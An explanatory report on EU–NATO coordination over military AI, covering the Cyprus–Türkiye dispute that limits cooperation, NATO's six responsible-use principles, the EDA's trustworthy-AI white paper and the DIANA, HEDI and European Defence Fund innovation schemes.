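# How the European Defence Agency and NATO coordinate on military AI

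## How the EU and NATO came to cooperate through their staffs, 2003 to 2023

The European Defence Agency (EDA) is the European Union body that helps member states plan, research and develop military capabilities together. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries that have promised to defend one another. Both are based in Brussels and work on artificial intelligence for armed forces. NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021, and the EDA published a white paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025. The EDA has no general cooperation agreement with NATO. Officials coordinate through briefings, expert meetings and exchanged documents, largely because a dispute between Cyprus and Türkiye has obstructed more formal cooperation since 2004.

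### What the agency can and cannot do

EU governments founded the European Defence Agency in 2004. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015) sets its current rules. The agency identifies military shortfalls, promotes common requirements, coordinates defence research and manages joint projects for governments that ask it to. It commands no forces, and because the decision leaves national powers over defence unchanged, it cannot oblige a country to buy, build or regulate anything.

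All 27 EU states now belong to the agency. Their defence ministers run it through a Steering Board, where the European Commission has a seat but no vote. The board usually decides by qualified majority, a weighted vote, but any minister can stop a vote by citing important reasons of national policy. According to the European Defence Agency (2026), ministers agreed in May 2026 to strengthen the agency in steps over three years, with more research and a dedicated structure for joint procurement.

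NATO has a standing military command and collective defence plans, which the agency lacks. Its planners work out which capabilities those plans require and divide them among the allies as targets. The agency's nearest equivalent, the Coordinated Annual Review on Defence (CARD), tracks national spending and plans but sets no such targets, as Ellison and Fiott point out in *Between the Berlaymont and the Glass Palace* (2026), a study for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS).

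Twenty-three countries belong to both the EU and NATO. Nine allies are outside the EU: Albania, Canada, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four EU states are outside NATO: Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta. Of these four, Cyprus presents the most difficulty for cooperation between the two organisations. Officials in Vienna and Dublin told Ellison and Fiott that neutrality does not keep them from practical cooperation.

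### How the Cyprus dispute limits cooperation

The EU and NATO settled how to work together between 2001 and 2003. According to NATO's own history, they exchanged letters in January 2001, issued a declaration in December 2002 and agreed a framework for cooperation in March 2003. Part of that framework, the "Berlin Plus" arrangements, lets the EU draw on NATO planning and assets for its own operations. They also signed an agreement that month on exchanging classified information under common protection rules, according to the international law site Völkerrechtsblog. The trouble began soon afterwards, when Cyprus joined the EU on 1 May 2004.

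Türkiye, whose troops have held the north of Cyprus since 1974, does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus. According to Simonet (2023), in *The third EU-NATO joint declaration (10 January 2023)*, Türkiye kept Cyprus out of the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme of practical cooperation with individual non-members, leaving it the only EU state in neither NATO nor the Partnership. Cyprus retaliated by blocking an arrangement between Türkiye and the European Defence Agency. It also blocked a security agreement between Türkiye and the EU, without which the EU cannot pass its secret documents to NATO.

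Türkiye can block decisions in NATO, which decides by consensus, and Cyprus can block any arrangement between the European Defence Agency and an outsider, which the EU's governments must approve unanimously. Cypriot officials complain that Türkiye blocks information sharing between NATO and the agency, according to Politis' *Cyprus EU Presidency Sparks Anxiety Over Europe's Defence Agenda*. Türkiye bases its position on arrangements from the early 2000s, and the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The European Union Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP)* calls on all allies and European partners to implement that "agreed framework" in full.

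The effects show first in meetings between governments. Ambassadors to NATO sit in the North Atlantic Council, and their EU counterparts sit in the Political and Security Committee. The two bodies resumed joint sessions in 2025 after a three-year gap, but *The Union, the Star and the Eagle* (Spatafora, 2026), a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), finds that the sessions remain "largely formal". NATO's *Eleventh progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2026) lists three such meetings in the year to May 2026. Only one was a formal session, and it covered Althea, the EU peacekeeping force in Bosnia that relies on Berlin Plus. The ambassadors met informally on the much more urgent subjects of Ukraine and the movement of troops across Europe.

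Joint planning suffers more. Spatafora reports that disputes between member states have blocked it outright, and that NATO does not let EU staff see the classified parts of its defence planning. A decade earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2014) had already reported that the two organisations could not openly discuss security and intelligence, although they were twenty minutes apart by bus. In the European Defence Agency's *2024 Long-Term Review* (2024), ministers still listed two agreements they wanted with NATO, one on exchanging classified information and the other a general Administrative Arrangement.

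Officials have found ways around some of the limits on sharing information between the EU and NATO. Individual allies invite EU staff to their own consultations with NATO's planners, and several EU states invite NATO staff to their CARD meetings. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and some others also send the same military representative to both organisations' military committees, so their governments can bring together a good deal of information that the two headquarters cannot exchange directly. Cyprus and Türkiye cannot do this because each belongs to only one of the organisations.

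The dispute also determines which non-EU allies can join the agency's projects. An outside country needs an Administrative Arrangement, and work on one can begin only once the country has a security agreement with the EU in force, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA's Relations with Third Parties*. Member states still approve participation case by case, and the outside country has no part in decisions. The agency lists arrangements with two non-EU allies, Norway (2006) and the United States (2023). Its other partners are Switzerland, Serbia, Ukraine, the European Space Agency and the procurement body OCCAR. Türkiye, the United Kingdom and Canada have no arrangement, although the last two have signed broader defence partnerships with the EU. The Turkish defence ministry therefore cannot ask to join an agency project on AI, as the American and Norwegian ministries can.

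The agency has only narrower documents with NATO itself, such as letters exchanged in 2010 with Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that works on future capabilities, and in 2013 with NATO's cyber defence centre.

### Three declarations and 74 proposals

By 2016 the two organisations had, in the words of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *NATO presence and exercises within and outside Europe* (2016), "learned to cooperate informally" wherever their operations coincided, from Kosovo to the Horn of Africa. The first joint declaration, which their leaders signed beside NATO's Warsaw summit in July 2016, turned that habit into a programme. It covered seven areas:

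- hybrid threats, which mix military pressure with sabotage or disinformation
- operational cooperation
- cyber security and defence
- defence capabilities
- defence industry and research
- exercises
- helping partner countries build up their own defences

In December 2016 the EU and NATO councils endorsed 42 proposals for practical work in these areas, and a year later they added 32, making up the 74 "common proposals" on which the staffs still report. The two councils endorsed them in parallel, so they did not need a joint decision. Ellison and Fiott credit the 2016 declaration with keeping relations from stalling during Donald Trump's first presidency, but note that it did little about Cyprus and Türkiye.

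A second declaration followed in Brussels in July 2018. It called for faster progress on military mobility (moving troops and equipment across borders), counter-terrorism, protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the role of women in peace and security. Neither text had a heading for emerging technology, and the closest topic was defence research.

That changed with the third declaration, on 10 January 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, had announced it for 2021. Simonet considers tension between Türkiye and Cyprus one possible cause of the delay, alongside disagreement over how to mention China. In the text on NATO's website, the signatories undertake to "expand and deepen our cooperation" on a list of subjects that includes "emerging and disruptive technologies". Both organisations use this term for AI, quantum computing,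 autonomy and similar fields, but the declaration does not mention AI by name. It also preserves each organisation's autonomy in decision-making and encourages the "fullest possible involvement" of NATO allies outside the EU in EU initiatives, and of EU members outside NATO in NATO initiatives. Simonet found no joint strategy or plan of action in the declaration, but it gave officials the political backing to start regular talks about technology.

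### How the staffs work together

The most common form of contact is the cross-briefing, in which an official from one organisation briefs a committee of the other on current work. NATO officials brief the European Defence Agency's Steering Board, and the agency briefs NATO's conference of national armaments directors. Subjects in the year to May 2025 included AI and quantum technology, according to the *Tenth progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2025) from the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. Spatafora considers the exchange useful in itself because each side learns of the other's plans and concerns before they become fixed. The total number of briefings since 2016 passed 325 in May 2025 and 340 a year later. If these rounded figures are comparable, the pace has slowed from about 36 briefings a year to perhaps 15, although the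 latest report describes the dialogue as having "intensified".

A Structured Dialogue is a standing series of staff meetings on one subject. The first, on military mobility, dates from 2018. There are now seven, and the other six cover resilience, climate change, space, cyber, the defence industry, and emerging and disruptive technologies. In the climate dialogue, for example, staffs held an opening meeting in February 2024, and experts then discussed four narrower topics, including the energy transition and military training. Staffs used the experts' findings at a second plenary in March 2025 to choose subjects for further meetings, the first of which took place that May. The staff who attend cannot commit a government. The meetings give them a shared understanding of what each side is doing and, at best, lead one side to make a change under its own procedures.

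The EU–NATO Steering Group, which sits above these meetings, guides the staffs and checks that they follow up on what they agreed. Roughly once a year the staffs publish a progress report on the 74 proposals. EU governments do not vote on its contents. In June 2026, for example, the Council of the EU "took note" of the eleventh report, as Agence Europe's *EU and NATO continue to make progress in their partnership* (2026) reported. Because the staffs are reporting on their own work, and many entries record that a meeting took place without describing what changed afterwards, the reports are good evidence that the staffs are in contact but weaker evidence of what that contact achieves.

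### One army for two organisations

A country that belongs to both the EU and NATO uses the same armed forces for both, which officials call the "single set of forces" principle. In the progress reports, this means that any equipment such a country develops, alone or with others, remains available for both EU and NATO operations, subject to its government's decision.

Countries that belong to both organisations have a practical reason to want compatible AI rules, because they use the same forces for NATO and the EU. Suppose the Dutch army adopts software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, and the same soldiers use it in a NATO battlegroup and on an EU mission. If the two organisations expected different safety tests or different forms of human oversight, the Dutch ministry would have to satisfy both or go without the software on some deployments. It would face this problem regardless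 of what happened in the dispute over Cyprus.

Parallel projects still arise despite the shared forces. Ellison and Fiott point to military command software, for which 22 allies are developing a cloud system through NATO while a group of EU states is building a similar one. France, Belgium and Sweden are in both projects. Ellison and Fiott do not consider the overlap a fault in itself, since a spare system can be useful, but armies that take part in both projects will need the two systems to work together.

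### Proposals for loosening the limits

Ellison and Fiott want change from the top, because staffs "can only do so much within the existing institutional permission structure". They would rewrite Berlin Plus so that the EU could use NATO's command structure for the defence of Europe as well as for peacekeeping. They would also hold joint meetings of the two ambassadors' councils on single issues, beginning with the Mediterranean, and align the two sides' defence planning. They concede that joint meetings would immediately raise the question of Cyprus's seat, and then lead to disputes over who hosts and who chairs.

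Spatafora makes more modest proposals, calling for broader Structured Dialogues, joint exercises and better information exchange "where possible". These don't require a settlement between Turkey and Cyprus, so they are more likely to happen, but they would not remove the block on sharing classified material. He also expects friction between Europe and the Trump administration to make even cooperation between staffs more difficult. Ellison and Fiott observe that NATO's leaders have little reason to publicise cooperation with the EU while the US government is openly sceptical of it.

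*Reforming European Security*, from the Turkish think tank EDAM, proposes a bargain over the dispute itself. Ankara would help to break the impasse without recognising Cyprus, and in return the EU would open its defence schemes to Türkiye and other non-EU allies. Cyprus and Greece refuse the second part of this bargain. In October 2025 the Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, said that no country occupying a member state's territory could take part in the EU's defence funding "under any circumstances" (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus position on Turkish involvement in Safe programme adopted by EU*, 2025). Greece said it would veto Turkish participation in SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence loan scheme.

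By July 2026 the Cypriot government was saying that EU leaders had also linked the progress Türkiye wants with progress on Cyprus. Politis' *NATO Summit Highlights Turkey's Rising Star* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres hoped to have a strategic agreement on the island by the end of the year to pass on to his successor.

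## NATO's AI principles and the agency's white paper, 2020 to 2026

NATO and the agency have each produced a text on responsible AI for the armed forces they share. NATO's governments agreed on six short principles, and the agency published an expert paper of about a hundred pages. The texts have much in common but differ in political weight, and only the agency's paper goes into engineering detail.

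### The agency's taxonomy and first action plan

The European Defence Agency started by seeking a shared set of AI terms, so that member states could mark out areas for joint research. In August 2020 it published an article on future military uses of AI, parts of which appear in *Artificial Intelligence* by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. The agency was also preparing an action plan and a research agenda, and it consulted companies at a workshop covered in Army Recognition's *European Defence Agency workshop with industry on artificial intelligence*. Mircea Geoană, then NATO's Deputy Secretary General, wrote in the agency's magazine, *European Defence Matters* (2020), that the two organisations could do more together on AI and autonomous systems.

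The European Defence Agency's Defence Technology Taxonomy, a classification of military technologies whose second version dates from 2021, has a chapter on AI. It contains little about trustworthiness, as a group of experts pointed out in the agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), known as the TAID white paper. The agency's Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence for Defence does cover trusted AI, and calls for work on verification (checking that a system meets its specification), validation (checking that it does what its users need) and certification. The white paper grew out of that part of the plan.

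### NATO's six principles

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021. In the summary that NATO published, allies set themselves four aims: to lead by example in responsible military use, to adopt AI faster and in compatible ways, to protect their own AI technology, and to guard against hostile uses of AI. They also committed themselves to six Principles of Responsible Use:

- **Lawfulness:** Armed forces develop and use AI within national and international law, including the laws of war and, where it applies, human rights law.
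- **Responsibility and accountability:** People apply care and judgement, and it is clear which humans are responsible.
- **Explainability and traceability:** People can understand a system well enough for its purpose and can review its sources and procedures.
- **Reliability:** Every system has a defined job, and its owners test its safety, security and robustness in that job throughout its life.
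- **Governability:** Operators can interact with the system properly, detect unintended effects, and disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.
- **Bias mitigation:** Developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias in software and data.

The original text relies heavily on the word "appropriate". Allies promise "appropriate levels of judgment", "appropriately understandable" systems and "appropriate human-machine interaction". They do not promise that a person will approve every strike, and they do not rule out any class of weapon. Governments with different national policies could all accept this wording, but an engineer cannot test whether a system is appropriate without knowing its purpose and users.

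NATO's AI principles are a political commitment and a "baseline" for allies, some of which already had their own principles. They do not override existing national or international obligations.

### The review board and the 2024 revision

NATO gave the Data and AI Review Board (DARB) the job of turning the principles into procedures. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO, the board is to produce toolkits for responsible AI and a certification standard. This will be a process standard, covering how teams develop and check their systems, and it need not set a minimum level of performance. Leaders of NATO's own AI projects periodically assess their work against the principles, and NATO's staffs will have to comply with the standard "once issued". Allies may choose whether to use the toolkits in their national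 forces.

Allies revised the strategy in 2024, largely in response to generative AI. NATO's summary of the revision keeps the six principles and changes the four aims only slightly, but it extends the list of desired outcomes from six to nine. One of these is "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools for responsible adoption. Neither this summary nor the board's founding text records that the board has issued the certification standard. Without it, compliance inside NATO depends on teams assessing their own projects.

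The revision promoted adopting AI more strongly than checking it. Allies want "measurable steps" to bring AI into their forces through commitments in NATO's defence planning process. The toolkits for responsible use remain optional for allies, and the board must avoid "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption. But the allies also called for alliance-wide arrangements for testing AI, drawing on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups.

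### Why the EU's AI law leaves a gap

The EU's AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, imposes heavier duties on AI systems that carry greater risk. It exempts systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exemption reflects the division of powers in the EU, where national security remains the responsibility of member states.

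The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so if an army and a civilian rescue service use the same search drone, the civilian use can bring the drone under the Act. The TAID white paper covers the problem of systems that must satisfy both civilian and military rules, but only in a few notes and questions, including how to enable the use of AI "when in peace time".

The AI Act excludes purely military systems, and the EU has no equivalent law for them. The agency cannot regulate, and NATO's principles do not commit the four EU states outside the alliance. Each defence ministry must therefore decide what evidence to demand before it accepts an AI system. The white paper gives all 27 ministries a common source of ideas for making that decision.

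### Who wrote the white paper

The project began at a workshop in September 2023, where more than 200 people discussed trusted AI and standards, and companies and academics submitted 50 proposals. The agency then set up a volunteer working group. Its membership list names 42 people, including four from the Italian, Spanish and Romanian defence ministries and one from the EU's diplomatic service, but nobody from a NATO body. Ten of the paper's 16 named authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales, Indra and the missile maker MBDA. These authors know how engineers build and test military systems, but their employers stand to sell AI to the ministries that would apply the paper's advice.

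The group submitted its text to EU defence ministries for approval on 9 December 2024. The document history lists the ministries as approvers but does not date their decision. The agency published the paper in May 2025 as "food for thought", "without raising any commitment or obligation from the Member States". The ministries' approval therefore did not make the paper policy, whereas allied governments adopted NATO's principles as their own commitments.

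### From a scenario to a list of requirements

The working group took its definition of AI from the AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, but not simpler software that only follows rules written by people. The group added that a military version must also account for doctrine and for an enemy trying to make the system fail. NATO's public summaries do not define AI, although the 2024 revision distinguishes AI built for one task from models that can perform many.

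The group's method starts with a scenario that combines a use, such as defence against drones, with a strategic, operational or tactical level of command. Planners then work out which laws and standards apply and compare these demands with what their forces can already do. Next, they define the exact problem that AI should solve. Finally, they assess what military advantage remains once the system complies with those laws and standards. This order is meant to keep a ministry from buying AI before it has identified a lawful use for it.

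To help measure whether the resulting requirements are met, the European Defence Agency's white paper lists 45 properties, from accuracy and explainability to maintainability and data balance. Designers link each risk to one or more properties, choose a metric for each, and build in countermeasures before the main design review. Testers later use the same metrics to check whether the countermeasures worked, and the military customer decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

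Another 18 requirements cover how people work with the machine. Interfaces should always make clear who has control. Designers should model situations in which a human is the main backup, including the effects of boredom, fatigue and a lost communications link, and operators should train often enough to be able to take over. These requirements make NATO's phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction" somewhat more specific. The working group did not settle how much control humans must keep. It called "meaningful human control" one of the most contentious areas in the field and accepted that some urgent operations might have no human in the loop, provided that strict ethical rules and fail-safe mechanisms applied.

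### How the white paper uses NATO's principles

The white paper lists NATO's principles among the frameworks that planners can consult once they have a scenario. The others include the OECD's principles, the EU's ethics guidelines, several international technical standards and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. Planners are to choose among the frameworks according to the scenario and jurisdiction. The group described NATO's six principles and review board accurately but did not tell ministries to follow the principles. It did recommend that all design, testing and use comply with the seven requirements in the EU's guidelines, which include privacy and environmental wellbeing, neither of them a NATO principle.

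The group borrowed one definition, that of governability, word for word from NATO. NATO's other principles have close counterparts among the 45 properties and the recommendations, as the table shows.

| NATO principle | Nearest match in the white paper | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Legal analysis of each scenario; a list of treaties to respect | The list includes the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States has not joined |
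| Responsibility and accountability | Two properties with similar names; a map of roles | The map separates legal responsibility, technical responsibility and operation |
| Explainability and traceability | Explainability, interpretability, traceability and transparency | The white paper also covers what an operator needs to see during a mission |
| Reliability | Reliability, robustness, testability and others | The white paper sets out stages of testing, including checks during use |
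| Governability | Governability, in identical words; controllability | The white paper adds requirements for training and handovers of control |
| Bias mitigation | Bias, data balance and representative data | The white paper treats poor coverage of battlefield conditions as a data problem too |

The group was also critical of lists like NATO's. It counted about 80 papers on ethical AI from governments, companies and international bodies, and argued that their lists of desirable attributes are too abstract to guide developers, do not help when two values conflict, and omit military concerns such as effectiveness and proportionality. The last criticism is weaker against NATO's list than against civilian ones, because NATO's lawfulness principle includes the laws of war, which require proportionality in attack. NATO's principles are too abstract on their own, though NATO set up its review board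 to address this.

The group's alternative is "value-based engineering", which follows a published international standard. A project team first describes how and where it will use a system, then asks the people affected which values are at stake, and finally turns those values into software functions or organisational rules. A certified "Value Lead" trained in ethics and technology oversees the work. This ties ethics to a particular system, which NATO's list cannot do. However, the group also produced lists of its own: the 45 properties, the 18 human requirements and ten ethical recommendations, some as general as "all systems should be transparent".

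### Testing, monitoring and sovereignty

The white paper goes furthest beyond NATO's principles in its account of engineering. It adapts a "W-shaped" life cycle from civil aviation. Developers define requirements, prepare data, train a model and test it on ordinary computers. They then install it on the hardware it will run on, such as a drone's onboard processor, and test it again. The second test matters because engineers often have to shrink a model to fit a small processor, which can change its behaviour.

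War also leaves less time for testing. In the group's example, an enemy covers its anti-aircraft batteries with vegetation overnight, and a fighter aircraft's detection software no longer recognises them. The air force needs to retrain the model before the next day's mission, but repeating all the original tests would take too long. The group proposes "incremental qualification", in which authorities agree in advance on a faster set of checks for updates. NATO's reliability principle requires testing across the whole life cycle, but it contains no guidance on how much testing is enough for an overnight change.

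Because testing before deployment cannot cover everything an enemy might do, the group wants more "runtime assurance", meaning checks while the system is operating. A separate monitor watches for errors or for conditions the designers did not plan for. If it finds a problem, it can alert the operator, reduce the system's functions or switch to a backup. NATO's governability principle calls for the ability to detect and stop unintended behaviour, and runtime assurance is one way to build that ability.

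Sovereignty has no equivalent among NATO's principles. Drawing on an EU-funded air combat project, the group treats dependence on foreign technology as a risk to measure, because a supplier could cut off access or an adversary could exploit a hidden weakness. It does not propose a ban, and a ministry could accept a non-European component if an independent monitor could reliably detect misbehaviour. The group wants to assess software frameworks including TensorFlow and PyTorch, which both began at American companies. NATO would find it awkward to adopt the same test because the United States is a member, although the group also lists poor interoperability with allies as a danger to sovereignty.

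### The recommendations and the second action plan

The white paper ends with 14 recommendations to member states and EU defence organisations. The group wants a European repository of military AI risks, a risk management framework, and a standard way to evaluate general-purpose models used for tasks such as mission planning. It also asks for an updated taxonomy, a defence version of the EU's self-assessment checklist for trustworthy AI, and a plan for choosing technical standards. For testing, it points to the agency's network of more than 300 military test centres. NATO is seeking similar testing capacity through DIANA's network.

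The group expected its recommendations to contribute to version 2.0 of the agency's AI action plan. It is unclear whether member states have adopted that version. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the European Defence Agency describes a forum on autonomous systems in Tallinn in November 2025, which NATO attended. Participants stressed trustworthy AI, secure data and robust testing "in line with EDA's Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence", but the agency does not specify which version of the plan.

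### One command system under both frameworks

The white paper's first worked example is a command system for defending against a fast attack involving several threats at once. The European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) describes how AI would combine data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and pick out information about enemy equipment. The AI would then compare the threats and help officers choose the best available defence against each.

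To follow NATO's principles, an army that wanted to use this system against drones and cruise missiles would check that officers could apply the laws of war to each recommendation, and would name the people responsible for acting on it. It would keep a record of the sensor data behind the advice and test the software against the types of threat it is meant to handle. It would also look for gaps in the training data, such as too few examples from winter or from cities, and give operators a way to disengage the system. The principles leave the army to decide how to do each of these and what results would be good enough.

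Under the white paper's method, the army would first classify the case as tactical, with decisions due quickly, and identify everyone involved, from the chain of command to the software developers. The working group has already done this and judged the likely effects. It found 11 opportunities, including faster decisions, better recognition of threats and less work for operators. It also found eight risks, including high costs, failure during a mission, weak human control and advice that operators cannot understand. It rated two effects neutral because AI could improve knowledge of each side's intentions but a security breach could compromise the mission.

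The difference would matter in practice if the enemy sent a new kind of drone. Under NATO's reliability principle, the army should already have defined which threats the system can handle, and the new drone may fall outside that definition. A runtime monitor of the kind the white paper recommends could warn the operator that the system was facing unfamiliar conditions, and incremental qualification could then govern the retraining. If the system came from an American supplier, the white paper's method would also require assessing that dependence, which NATO's principles do not require.

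The worked case does not provide a pass-or-fail test for systems. The annex refers to the international bodies ISO and IEEE for applicable standards and does not mention NATO's principles. The group also left out the last step of its method, a judgement on whether the opportunities justify the risks. Each ministry would have to make that judgement itself, and two ministries could disagree about a system that their soldiers operate together.

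## Two innovation schemes for military technology, 2021 to 2026

Much of the AI that armies want comes from young companies that have never sold anything to a defence ministry. NATO looks for them through the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which allied leaders agreed to create in 2021. The European Defence Agency set up the Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI) in 2022. DIANA mainly funds and coaches start-ups, while HEDI concentrates on military trials. The European Commission holds most of the EU's money for defence innovation.

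### How a company goes through DIANA

DIANA begins by publishing a set of military problems, which it calls challenges. It bases them on the priorities of NATO and its members, trends in technology, and the likely market (NATO DIANA, 2026). The June 2026 call had six challenges, including logistics, air defence and the autonomy of uncrewed systems. None has AI in its title, but the challenges on autonomy and on sensing and data processing could cover many uses of AI.

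Companies had about a month to apply. Evaluators first score a short proposal on technical merit and on whether the product could have both civilian and military uses. They then assess a longer proposal for military relevance and commercial prospects, and the remaining applicants present their ideas online to a panel. NATO DIANA wants technology that has reached at least level 4 on the nine-level readiness scale, which roughly means it works in a laboratory. Universities and non-profit groups cannot apply.

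Each successful company receives €100,000 and a place on a six-month programme that starts in January. Mentors explain military procurement and introduce the company to investors and officers. Companies train at the network's 16 accelerator sites and can try out their products at more than 200 test centres. *Romania strengthens position in NATO's innovation network* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that DIANA's board has approved a 2027 budget that includes five new test centres in Romania.

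At the end of the programme, DIANA picks a few companies for its Mission Track, which offers each up to €300,000 more to demonstrate its product and find buyers. A separate Rapid Adoption Service can then award contracts on behalf of NATO or individual allies without another competition, though the allies still decide whether to buy.

Applications to DIANA have grown quickly. It chose its first 44 companies from 1,300 applications, Shephard Media reported. For 2026 it chose 150 from 3,680, or about 4%, according to DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA downselects record number of companies for 2026* (2025). The number advancing to the later stage has barely changed, from 14 of 72 companies in 2025 (NATO DIANA, 2025) to 15 of 150 in 2026 (NATO DIANA, 2026). On these numbers, grants to the 2026 companies come to about €19.5 million, excluding staff, sites and testing.

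### DIANA's AI challenge, the NATO Innovation Fund and Ukraine

For urgent needs, DIANA also runs "dynamic" challenges, which skip the accelerator programme. The first of 2026, *DIANA's Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters Challenge*, was about AI. DIANA asked for nearly finished software to help officers plan operations, run wargames and make decisions faster. The software has to work with platforms such as Maven Smart System NATO, which the American company Palantir makes and NATO's operational command already uses.

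NATO DIANA chose ten companies, gave each €100,000 and scheduled the demonstrations to finish by December 2026. The companies spend the first two months working out uses for their software with NATO staff and checking what security approval they would need. They then connect the software to a simulated platform and demonstrate it within six months. A good demonstration can lead directly to a contract for full deployment.

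The NATO Innovation Fund, which is separate from DIANA, is a €1 billion venture fund that several allied governments jointly finance. It buys shares in start-ups, whereas DIANA gives companies grants without taking any ownership.

On 29 October 2026 DIANA signed a memorandum with Ukraine, its first with a country outside the alliance. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026) promises extra funding for joint projects, without giving an amount. The two sides also plan to match their catalogues of military technology, including drones, radars and ground robots, and to consider Ukrainian combat experience when they choose priorities. They may run joint competitions and test products in Ukraine. The ministry mentions no change to the rule that keeps Ukrainian companies out of DIANA's annual call.

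### What HEDI does

EU defence ministers approved HEDI in May 2022. Its early work showed that promising ideas were not well enough connected to real military use, as the European Defence Agency's *HEDI 2.0* (2025) acknowledges. The agency relaunched HEDI in 2025 with four services.

One service monitors new technologies and companies. Another, the Innovators Forge, is the most similar to DIANA because it funds and mentors innovators as they turn an idea into a demonstrator. A third runs experiments with soldiers and looks for faster ways to buy what works. The last brings people together through a network of national innovation officials, which meets three or four times a year, and an annual event, which drew nearly 1,000 people to Kraków in 2025.

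The field trials, known as operational experimentation or OPEX, are HEDI's most concrete product so far. In summer 2025, six companies brought 18 drones and ground robots to an Italian army test centre near Rome to test how well the machines could carry supplies. The machines completed 333 missions over five weeks. Testers started with single machines, moved on to groups of the same type, and finally combined aircraft with ground vehicles, adding more interference as they went.

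The European Defence Agency's *Autonomous Systems for Cross-Domain Logistics* (2025) reports "robust safety" and "promising technological maturity", but it gives no scores for individual systems, so readers cannot tell which ones an army should buy. It is more specific in its criticism of European governments, stating that different national rules slow access to test areas and that procurement is not agile enough to get new technology to soldiers in time. The agency is using the results to write a "Rapid Adoption Blueprint", a guide to testing and introducing autonomous systems.

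Portugal hosted the next campaign, which began in September 2026 as part of its army's annual exercise. The agency scheduled another for 16 to 20 November at a Swiss army site in the Jura, according to The Brussels Times' *Switzerland steps into EU defence trials with focus on unmanned systems*. Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor NATO but has an Administrative Arrangement with the agency.

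The agency's booklet on HEDI gives no annual budget for the hub. The 2025 campaign cost €1.2 million in total, less than a tenth of what DIANA pays in first-round grants to the companies it selects in a single year.

### The Commission's money

The European Defence Fund is the EU's main source of money for joint military research and development. The Commission runs it with a budget of €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Startmag's *Here are the Italian companies that will receive EU funds for defense*. The fund usually pays groups of companies from several countries to work together, so its awards are much larger than DIANA's grants. In its 2025 round, the fund chose 57 of 410 proposals and awarded about €1 billion. Small and medium-sized companies made up 38% of the participants and received 21% of the money, according to the European Defence Fund's *EDF 2025 Call Results*.

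The EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS) is the Commission's programme for start-ups and smaller companies. The Commission planned it at about €2 billion, much of it from the European Defence Fund, so its budget overlaps with the fund's. *Circa 500 de startupuri au intrat în competiția UE pentru apărare* (Grosereanu, 2026) reported that EUDIS's own accelerator accepted 20 of 499 applicants in July 2026. Its acceptance rate was almost identical to DIANA's, and it is a closer match for DIANA than HEDI is.

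The Commission pays the agency to do some work on its behalf. The agency manages 42 European Defence Fund projects worth more than €300 million, according to Beyond the Horizon's *EDA Annual Report 2025*. HEDI cannot spend this money on start-ups of its choice, because it is reserved for those projects.

### One start-up in three countries

If a start-up makes software for recognising drones, and its owners and managers are all citizens and residents of the country where it is based, its options depend heavily on whether that country is France, the United Kingdom or Türkiye.

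| Scheme | In France | In the UK | In Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIANA's annual call | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply |
| HEDI field trials | Can take part | No regular route | No regular route |
| European Defence Fund and EUDIS | Can receive funding | No EU funding | No EU funding |
| European Defence Industry Programme | Can receive funding | Can supply a minority of components | Can supply a minority of components |

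DIANA treats the three versions alike. A company must have its legal seat, headquarters and main business in NATO countries, and citizens of NATO countries must control it and own most of it, according to EnSpire Oxford's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*.

EU funding is mainly for companies in the EU and associated countries such as Norway. It is less clear which countries' companies can take part in HEDI, but all six companies in the 2025 trials came from EU states. Switzerland has an arrangement with the agency, but neither the UK nor Türkiye has a similar one.

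The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) offers €1.5 billion in grants to strengthen defence production. At least 65% of a product's components, by cost, must come from the EU or associated countries. A British or Turkish start-up could therefore supply software for a European product as part of the remaining 35%, but could not be in charge of the design.

A company's ownership can matter as much as its location. If an American investor bought a controlling share of the French start-up, the company could still enter DIANA. But to keep its access to the European Defence Fund, it would normally need the French government to approve guarantees that the new owner could not interfere with the project or obtain sensitive information.

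The schemes overlap most for the French company, which could seek coaching, funding and test sites from both DIANA and EUDIS. It could also use the schemes in sequence, developing a prototype with DIANA, testing it with soldiers in a HEDI campaign, and then joining a larger European Defence Fund project. Its British and Turkish competitors could take only the first of these steps.

DIANA also excludes some companies that can take part in the trials. The Austrian company Schiebel brought two drones to the 2025 trials, but Austrian companies cannot enter DIANA's annual call because Austria is outside NATO.

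### Links between the schemes

The clearest formal link is a memorandum that the European Investment Fund, part of the European Investment Bank Group, signed with the NATO Innovation Fund in March 2024. The two funds agreed to cooperate on increasing investment in defence, security and resilience. NATO records the agreement but lists no investments resulting from it.

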